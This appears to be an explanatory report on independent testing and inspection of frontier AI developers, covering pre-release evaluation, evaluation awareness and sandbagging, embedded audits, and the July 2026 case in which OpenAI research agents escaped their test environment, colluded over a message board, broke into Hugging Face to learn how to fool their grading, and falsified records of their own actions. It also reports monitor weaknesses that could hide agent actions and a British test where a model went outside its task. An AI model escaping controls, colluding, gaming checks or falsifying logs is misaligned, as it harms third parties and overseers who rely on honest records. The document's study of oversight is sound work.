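Secrecy makes it hard for everyone else to decide how fast to act. The US National Security Agency wants the most sensitive government networks to speed up immediately, while Whitehouse considers Britain's 2031 target for high-priority services sufficient. The two may be protecting different things, since spies can collect classified messages now and decrypt them later. A hospital or a bank can't judge which deadline fits its risk without knowing what resources the attack requires.

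The companies could still make part of the claim checkable. Each could publish a hash of its technical report, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. Once the methods are public, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the company had not rewritten the report. If an attack is fast enough to run, a company could also accept a public key chosen by an outside cryptographer and return a forged signature. A public demonstration would tell attackers which algorithm to study, but the company could do it privately for a panel of named experts, like the group that reviewed the November papers.

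## Testing a model before release

In a pre-release evaluation, outsiders test a model while the developer can still change it or delay the launch. The developer decides who gets access, to which version and for how long. Outsiders also run only a minority of the tests that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal.

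Among independent evaluators, METR studies how much models can do without human help, SecureBio tests their abilities in biology, and Apollo Research looks for deception, such as a model hiding what it is doing. Governments also test models. Britain has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers mostly give these organisations access to their models by choice. NPR reported in September that no law required outside evaluation.

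The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, gives three reasons for inviting outside testers: to confirm the company's own results, to test with an independent method, and to supply expertise the company lacks. The reason affects the test's design, because a tester who wants an independent answer should build a new test instead of just confirming the company's score.

### Agreeing the terms

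Before the model arrives, the tester and the developer should have written answers to these questions:

- Which claim is the test meant to check, and what result would count against it?
- Which versions of the model will the tester get, and which safeguards will be on in each?
- How many working days and how much computing power will the tester have?
- What can the tester publish, and what can the company remove first?
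- What will the company do if the tester finds a problem?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which testers write, review and approve their experiments and a draft report before they receive the model. This helps most when time is short, because any preparation left until the model arrives takes time away from testing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

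SecureBio publishes the terms on which it tests models. Developers see its reports in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary. It also keeps some test tasks entirely private, gives developers only overall scores and forbids them to train on its tests. A developer that knew which questions its model had failed could fix those answers without making the model safer.

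### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, instead of the agreed five. It also cut the scope of its assessment, NPR reports, citing SecureBio's disclosure. Under SecureBio's standard, 20 days are often necessary.

Suppose a tester plans a 20-day test: four days to set up the software and confirm that the model runs properly, eight to find the prompts and tools that bring out its best work, five for the final runs, and three for experts to read the answers. If the test is cut to four days, the tester can't shrink every stage to a fifth, because setup takes about as long either way. The search for the model's best performance is the easiest stage to cut, but cutting it makes a dangerous model look weaker than it is. A one-day server failure would also use up a quarter of the four-day test, compared with 5% of the 20-day one.

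SecureBio had longer with the next version, 15 weekdays from first access to final report. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

The extra time let OpenAI fix a problem that SecureBio found, and let SecureBio test the model again. A four-day test would have been too short for this. One of SecureBio's tests asks a model to help get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate content filters switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full public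 safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, but an attacker might get past the filters, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

### The AEF-1 standard

The 20-day figure comes from AEF-1, a voluntary standard that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published in December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, founded and chairs the forum, according to the lab's *Governance* page. SecureBio helped write the standard. Evaluators fill in a checklist for each assessment and publish the answers, so readers can see where the assessment fell short of the standard.

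| Subject | SecureBio's practice | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access and resources | Requests a near-final model and one without safety training, and reports what it received | The developer can refuse, or allow only four days |
| Conflicts of interest | Discloses funding, and never accepts money that depends on the result | The checklist misses some conflicts |
| Control of the analysis | Chooses the methods and writes its own report | The evaluator may want to be invited back |
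| Methods and results | Reports the tests, settings, model versions and dates | Outsiders can't re-run private tests |
| Sensitive information | Removes hazardous details and trade secrets, and states whether this affects the conclusion | Readers have to trust that statement |

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the rules on conflicts of interest are full of loopholes. The checklist question about employment covers anyone on the evaluation team who works for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not someone who left such a job last month or is considering an offer. When METR assessed Anthropic before the company's planned share sale, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could still correctly answer "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, which went beyond what the question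 required.

The standard also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator of Anthropic, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held in it.

Some of these gaps are easy to close. The science journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could do the same. Excluding everyone with such ties would be much harder because the field has only a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. A longer disclosure form would let readers judge those ties themselves, but it would do little about the hope of future access, which affects even evaluators with no other connection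 to the company.

### What each level of access can show

A tester's access can range from an ordinary account to the model's weights, with several levels in between. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The table shows what a tester can learn at each level.

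| What the tester gets | What it can show | What it can't rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public product, after release | What an ordinary user can get from it | Dangerous abilities behind the safeguards |
| The launch version, safeguards on | Whether the attacks the tester tries get through | The same abilities, and attacks nobody tried |
| The same model with content filters off | Whether the model itself refuses | Ability at tasks it refuses |
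| A "railfree" version, which also lacks trained refusals | What someone could do after defeating every safeguard | That the safeguards are easy to defeat |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it wrote that it suspected a test or planned a shortcut | Suspicions it didn't write down |
| The weights, with permission to retrain | What a thief could get by training it further | Careless handling of the model by the company |

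SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows how much test results can depend on which version of a model is tested. The launch version refused the DNA-screening task, while the railfree version set a record on it. The railfree version reliably found a known way past one commercial screening program, though the method would be inconvenient for a criminal. A tester with only the launch version would have learned nothing about this ability, while one with only the railfree version could have measured it but not determined whether the public could use it.

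SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards only after OpenAI had released it to a limited group of trusted organisations. Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of safe biology requests, so it was not refusing biology questions indiscriminately.

Refusals also make models hard to compare, because SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its knowledge scores. On two of its tests, SecureBio found that only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher than a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, but those two had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. If one model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 24 of the other 40 right, it scores 60%. A model that answers all 100 and gets 55 right scores only 55%, although it showed more knowledge. The first model may also have refused the most dangerous questions. A railfree version avoids the problem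 because it attempts nearly every question.

Developers have good reason to be careful with versions of a model that lack safeguards, since attackers would want them. RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, worked with 39 experts to match types of access with their security risks. A developer can reduce the risk by having testers work on its premises or through a monitored connection, which does less harm to the test than withholding the version without safeguards. Government institutes face limits similar to those of independent evaluators. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* lists the US government's CAISI with METR and Apollo Research among the bodies that lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

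### Drawing out the best performance

A criminal might spend months finding the best way to use a model, so a tester who tries one plain prompt can badly underestimate the danger. Capability elicitation is the search for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many early evaluations treated models like chatbots. An agent needs tools, a scaffold to run it and enough time to finish the task. Because the developer usually knows its model best, SecureBio takes OpenAI's suggestions on elicitation, but it makes the final decisions itself.

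A tester who tunes prompts on the same tasks used for the final score will get an inflated result. Meta could similarly inflate its score by picking the best of 27 variants. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for a first look, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. A tester with 200 tasks might use 5, 145 and 50.

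Suppose the model solves 42% of the final 50 tasks, and the developer's warning line is 50%. The standard error is 7 points, so the true rate is probably between 28% and 56%, and the tester can't conclude that the model is below the line. Even with 100 final tasks, the range would be 32% to 52%, which still includes the line. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, so a tester who expects a close result can keep more tasks for the end.

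The range also doesn't account for better methods that the tester didn't find. A score that was still rising when time ran out suggests that such methods exist. For example, if the model gained ten points on the tuning tasks during the last two days, another week would probably have added more, and the report should describe 42% as a minimum.

Testers also need to read the transcripts, because errors can raise or lower a score. A model may score too low because it misread the instructions or quietly refused. It may score too high because it deleted a failing check or, like IQuest-Coder, found the solutions in the test environment. The network's guide refers testers to American government guidance on cheating and to a joint British and American paper on reading test logs.

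### From a score to a threshold

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% with its filters off, compared with 21.6% for the human expert baseline. This was roughly three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on two of SecureBio's other knowledge tests and slightly lower on the DNA-screening task (69.8% against 72.8%). SecureBio concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra remained highly capable but had not made a distinct step forward in biology.

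This comparison with the previous model is easier to defend than a judgment about whether the new model is dangerous. If the old safeguards were strong enough for the old model, and the new model is no more capable, the same safeguards should be enough, provided they still work. That condition is why the drop in refusals mattered more than any of the scores. But small gains can add up. Five releases that each gain three points would raise a score by 15, and each evaluator could truthfully report no great change. Measuring each release against a fixed threshold prevents such gains from going unnoticed.

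Risk thresholds are hard to apply because they describe harm, while tests measure skills. OpenAI's High level, for example, concerns whether a model could help novices. A high score on virology questions is some evidence that it could, but doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work. In a voluntary test, the developer decides how much evidence is enough, so the evaluator should state which results bear on which threshold and what further test would settle a doubtful case.

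### A British test of GPT-6 Astra

The British government used simulated hacking exercises to test whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its assigned task when the instructions did not mention internet access. The model went outside its task in 60 of 499 exercises, or 12%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 9% and 15%.

This need not contradict OpenAI's honeypot test, in which Astra never attacked a planted target. A model can learn to leave planted targets alone without learning the general rule that it should keep to its task. In the card, OpenAI discusses how its alignment tests relate to Astra's training and what they can show about its behaviour in new situations. An outside test with a different design is better evidence of that behaviour, since the developer is less likely to have trained the model on something similar.

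The 12% figure applies to one kind of instruction in a simulation. If the simulation were realistic, a security firm that ran 100 jobs with equally vague instructions could expect about 12 incidents. Without waiting for a better model, the firm can state in every task whether the agent may use the internet, block the connection if not, and check the logs.

### When the model suspects a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned in an open statement, quoted by NPR, that in settings where models believe nobody is watching, "we are losing the ability to evaluate them".

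If a tester runs 500 scenarios and sees no bad behaviour, the true rate is probably below 0.6%, by the rule of three. But if the model recognised 450 of them as tests, and always behaves well when it recognises a test, only 50 were informative and the limit rises to 6%. If the model doesn't write down its suspicions, the tester can't tell whether 500, 50 or none of the scenarios were informative.

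Transluce tested a related effect in August 2026 by changing who the model thought it was talking to while keeping the tasks the same. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the differences were small on average. But when models believed they were talking to AI lab employees, their answers tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this is no longer visible in newer models.

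The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to report, alongside the results, any suspicion a model writes down that it is being tested. Models can also fail tests on purpose, which is known as sandbagging and would make a dangerous-capability score too low. IAPS points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning, so it wants governments to set minimum standards for keeping that reasoning readable.

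A bad result is harder to dismiss than a good one, but a model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort both. A model that thinks an exercise is a game may break rules it would follow on a real network, and some of the 60 incidents in the British test could have happened for this reason. The testers would need to see the model's reasoning to find out, and even that might not settle the question.

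Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants testers to sample a model's work when there are no signs that it is being watched. Steinhardt told Krywko that this doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Sampling and constructed tests fit different stages. Before launch, the closest thing to ordinary use is the work of the developer's own staff, which OpenAI replayed with Astra. Only constructed tests can show how a model responds to a situation that hasn't come up yet.

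The tests still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that today's models don't game their tasks to serve a long-term goal beyond the current task.

### Writing the conclusion

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests, so that the public can see what each test measures, how the testers ran it and how the results informed decisions. An outside evaluator should report the same things, along with anything it lacked the time or access to do.

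After a four-day test like SecureBio's, a careful conclusion might read: "In four business days we tested one launch version and one version without safeguards. On our knowledge tests, the model scored no higher than its predecessor. We dropped two planned tests and stopped tuning while scores were still rising, so we can't rule out greater ability. We did not assess whether the safeguards hold." A developer could fairly quote the second sentence, but not shorten the whole conclusion to "independent testers found no increased risk". Anyone who reads that line in a launch post should look up the evaluator's own report.

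SecureBio also promises to publish corrections and to state in its public report when it believes its access was insufficient. Hazardous details still have to be removed, but SecureBio must state in the report whether removing them materially affects the conclusions, so readers know how much they can rely on the remaining text.

### Do companies act on the findings?

Pre-release testing is supposed to lead to changes like the one OpenAI made to GPT-6.2 Astra, but public evidence of such changes is scarce. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 1,120 separate findings about frontier models in these reports, it classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible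 safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk.

For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. Governments did little more. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% can include findings that companies acted on quietly, because a response counted only if the company itself announced a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. SecureBio's account of the GPT-6.2 Astra change would not be enough on its own, because OpenAI would have to document the change and credit the finding. Companies may have legitimate reasons for silence when disclosing a fix would reveal a weakness. The study therefore can't show whether companies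 neglected a finding or fixed the problem privately, and customers and legislators can't tell either. Companies could clear up most of the doubt by publishing a sentence or two about each finding.

The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up would help companies respond more consistently. An evaluator could ask for some of these procedures in the original agreement, such as a deadline for the company to reply publicly to each serious finding. A developer that wanted credit for outside testing would lose little by accepting. But an evaluator that can't hold a company to five agreed days is in a weak position to insist.

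## Inspecting a developer from the inside

About 95% of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, without the safeguards its customers get. Tests of models intended for release would not have covered these agents. Outsiders need access inside a company to check how it uses AI in its own work or whether it follows its own safety rules.

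In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's, usually while working in its offices (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). METR took part in three between March and August 2026, all short and all at the developer's invitation.

### What a released model can't show

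After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often its models attack systems outside their assigned task. The company found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. If a model made such attacks in 20% of runs in the research set-up and 0.2% in the product, an outsider who ran the product 300 times would have a 55% chance of seeing none. Whether or not they saw one, they would learn nothing about the research set-up.

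Claims about oversight are even harder to check from outside. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests where the attack began. As with Workado's 98%, a checker needs to know what the percentage covers, and only someone who could see how OpenAI assigned its monitors could find out.

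A tester who receives only the final version of a model also can't see some of the ways its behaviour changed while it was being trained. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, for example, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%.

Other industries have long had inspectors on site. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps staff permanently inside the largest banks. These inspectors have legal authority, which AI evaluators lack.

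### What the agreement has to settle

The table gives the main choices, with the options that Charnock and colleagues describe and the ones they recommend.

| Choice | Options | Recommended starting point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | One incident or system, up to all safety practices | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can reach, and model alignment (whether models behave as their developer intends) |
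| Access | Live systems, staff, documents, or a mixture | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work, and a reason for every refusal |
| Duration and timing | A fixed term, a flexible one, or a permanent presence; on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | Permanent, with a targeted investigation after any serious incident |
| Redaction | Anything non-public, or only narrow categories | Narrow categories, and the evaluator states whether the cuts affect the conclusions |
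| Publication | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Escalation | No set route, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government body | The senior employee first, then the board |

Evaluators need access to a developer's systems, staff and documents together because each exposes gaps in the others. Suppose a company's policy requires a person to review every serious alert within a day. An evaluator can set off a harmless test alert, ask the engineer on duty what happened to it, and pull the records of the last 50 real alerts. If the company reviewed 42 of them in time, it followed its policy 84% of the time. Companies may want to label test alerts so that they don't disrupt real work, but then someone has to hide the label from the staff being tested.

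A fixed-term inspection is easy to plan, but nobody knows how long it should take until they have seen the systems, and its findings go out of date as the company changes its models and monitors. A permanent team avoids both problems and can check whether repairs last. But it needs more trained evaluators than exist, and people who share an office with a company for years may grow too close to it. Charnock et al. suggest rotating staff, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings.

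Redaction is the hardest term to get right, because a company with an unlimited right to cut secrets could also cut embarrassing findings. Some agreements might even let the company block publication, which would make more companies willing to take part but would mislead the public. If ten companies host inspections, four come out badly and three of those four block their reports, the public sees seven reports with one bad result, a failure rate of 14% instead of the real 40%.

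Inspections also create a legal risk for developers, because a court could order them to disclose the findings. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on its data breach. While inspections remain voluntary, developers can avoid creating such documents by refusing to let evaluators in. Charnock and colleagues think careful terms can reduce this risk but accept that developers will have to bear some of it, since an inspection that could never find anything embarrassing would be worthless.

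### Four levels of assurance

Inspections described as independent can differ greatly in depth. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such inspections apart. A higher level means the auditor had more access, spent more time and relied less on the company's word.

Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, close to the best outside testing that companies already allow. At level 2 the auditor sees more private information and examines the organisation as well as its models. At level 3 the auditor has deeper and longer access and relies less on the company's own statements. Level 4 is continuous and should be reliable even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor, which governments would want before relying on such an audit in a treaty. The paper treats level 1 as a baseline for the industry and level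 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Suppose a company claims that no AI agent could reach its model weights last quarter. An auditor near the bottom of the scale might read the access policy and a sample of logs that the company exported. Further up, the auditor would choose the sample, question the engineers and draw the logs directly from the system that records them. At the top, the auditor would need records that the company could not have altered.

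### Six days at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone without internet access. Some tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Between 8 and 13 July, agents got around the controls on their test environment, used login details that people had left exposed online, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

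Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a customer, contacted the company because it was worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried it out. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), answers seven agreed questions. These cover the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark itself contributed.

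The plan was for two days on site. It became six because the investigators kept finding that they had too little data.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What the investigators could tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Not enough for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | Most of the attack was missing from them |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly all of the agents' communication, and signs that some records were false |

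METR discovered the gap with a simple method that any inspector can copy. The agents had left messages for one another on an improvised message board, and OpenAI had supplied copies of the board and the transcripts. METR drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack. It then searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and found three of the agents. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 attack messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

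OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a plain text search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, so the true share is probably above 95%. For 93 of those messages, they also found the exact action that wrote the message. Many transcripts had pieces missing, so METR estimates that it could read a little over 90% of the activity.

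The extra visits changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. If OpenAI had limited them to two days, the public report would have relied on transcripts without warning readers about the falsification.

### Two accounts of the same attack

OpenAI and the independent firms both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and theirs was 91, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

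| Subject | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who took part | Two models, and what each did | About 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| Why they attacked Hugging Face | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so as to fool it |
| Falsified records | No observed attempt affected the logs that its graders and monitors see | At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified entries |
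| Damage to Hugging Face | Agents ran code on 41 production machines and copied four private code collections | Outside the scope |
| Warning signs and response | Alerts in June and early July, detection on 19 July | Outside the scope |
| Causes in training | Cheating rose during training | Outside the scope |

The outside investigators' largest addition is their account of how the agents worked together. The 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. The investigators also looked for agents that tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

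METR and OpenAI disagree about the agents' motive, and the difference affects what OpenAI should fix. OpenAI describes attempts to trick the scoring, but explains the attack as a search for solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce a passing answer to any task within hours. Their written reasoning shows that they expected a second check, which would reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and that they went to Hugging Face for clues about it. OpenAI had never switched such a check on. Locking away the answers would therefore have done little to stop these agents, who could already produce passing ones.

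The accounts also seem to conflict over the falsified records. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs from the transcripts it gave the investigators, in which case both statements could be true. The falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests, though it can't rule out having missed subtler ones. Nobody has settled the point publicly. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

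### What the terms kept out

The agreement excluded nearly everything about OpenAI's conduct, including its safeguards, investigation and planned repairs, so OpenAI is the main source on the most awkward part of the story. By its own account, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack followed within days. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but the firm had been brought in to assist OpenAI's lawyers, and it did not publish its own report alongside the other two.

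Whether OpenAI missed the signs is also central to California's lawsuit, but the 91-page independent report does not cover that question.

OpenAI could redact any private information apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. It cut some figures and details of how the main model was trained, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases. Like SecureBio, they kept the right to state whether anything important was missing. They state on the first page that nothing was, except where noted.

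METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders to investigate. They write that this influenced some of their choices in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

METR had already proposed that a full investigation should let investigators run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, investigators got nearly complete transcripts and talked to nine researchers. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away, and their investigation did not cover training.

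They also had to take OpenAI's word that it had not edited the transcripts and that nothing critical happened between 26 June and 6 July. This puts the work much nearer the bottom of the four-level scale than the top, although tracing messages did provide a check on what the company had handed over.

### When an AI reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of words long. If the average was 1.5 million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read the full set. The investigators had six days on site, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and the investigators read samples and selected passages of the transcripts themselves.

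They give three reasons to doubt the result. The first is error. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified records missed the agent that had founded the message board, so the count of 96 is a minimum.

They also suspect that GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis was slanted, because it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to re-examine the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

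Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis could have been dishonest, because it was one of the two models in the attack and ran about 5% of the agents. METR found no sign of lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Using a rival company's model would have raised a confidentiality problem, but OpenAI might have gotten a second reading without sharing the transcripts by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines.

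These doubts apply to some findings more than others. The figure of 1,200 agents matches the number of transcripts found by a plain text search, which anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of 700 depends on an AI's judgment of whether each agent had joined the attack. People could test it by checking 50 of the agents that the AI left out. If three of them had taken part, then around 36 of the 600 or so left out probably had too, and the total would still be close to 700. Statements about what the agents wanted are the least certain, since they depend on which passages the AI selected.

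An investigator in a similar position should plan time for reading results as well as for computing. The team ran 12 searches across all the transcripts but did not have time to use much of the results from at least three of them, including one about agents that evaded security checks.

### The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies had also let METR examine the systems that monitor their agents in ordinary use. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its monitoring, and found several previously unknown weaknesses that could have let agents act unseen. At least one could be found only by someone with detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another in less than 24 hours. The best argument for this kind of work is that a weakness does far less harm if an outside evaluator finds it before an agent does.

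The pilot does not appear to have examined whether staff act on the monitors' alerts, and Charnock and colleagues found no sign of a formal way to complain if Anthropic had refused to fix something.

METR included the results in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire. According to The Decoder, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of a test environment or faking results. The true number could be much higher, because the list is unlikely to include incidents that no one at a company noticed. METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish, but it removed some supporting detail without marking each cut.

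The pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation but on stricter terms. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring system, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors.

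OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the evaluators could not reveal what it had cut. The monitoring had weaknesses in July. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched those affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this. A return visit of a few days, agreed in advance, would have settled whether the patches worked. METR and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more open.

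### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company, with desks, laptops and permissions like those of its own risk staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar commitment. On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

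Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that is at least $400 million a year, about a thousand times the value of the computing that the Hugging Face investigators used. The arrangement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now and that, on the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. METR was in talks to take part with its own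 money.

The announcement left most of the choices in the earlier table open. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Amodei has proposed that a company could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is broad enough that this rule would probably have allowed many of the cuts to the Hugging Face report, which OpenAI justified on intellectual property grounds. The evaluator's right to state whether a cut matters would protect readers better than the list of categories.

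When Accenture's first report appears, readers can judge it fairly quickly by checking whether it states the dates of the work, any access requests Anthropic refused, which findings the evaluators confirmed themselves, and which repairs they went back to test.

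## What governments can require before and after release

OpenAI agreed to give METR inside access, and Anthropic chose Accenture itself. Governments can take some of those choices away from developers. They can require a company to publish documents, report incidents, hire an auditor, submit a model to government testers or hold back a release. American states have focused on the first three requirements. The federal government has relied on requests, backed once by export controls, and the European Union has the widest formal powers.

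| Tool | Where it applies | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Who verifies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | California now, New York and Illinois in stages from 2027 | A new or substantially modified model | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two | Nobody routinely, but the attorney general can sue |
| Incident reports | California within 15 days, New York and Illinois within 72 hours | A "critical safety incident" | As above | The state agency that receives the report |
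| Outside audit | Illinois from 2028 | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million | An auditor the developer hires |
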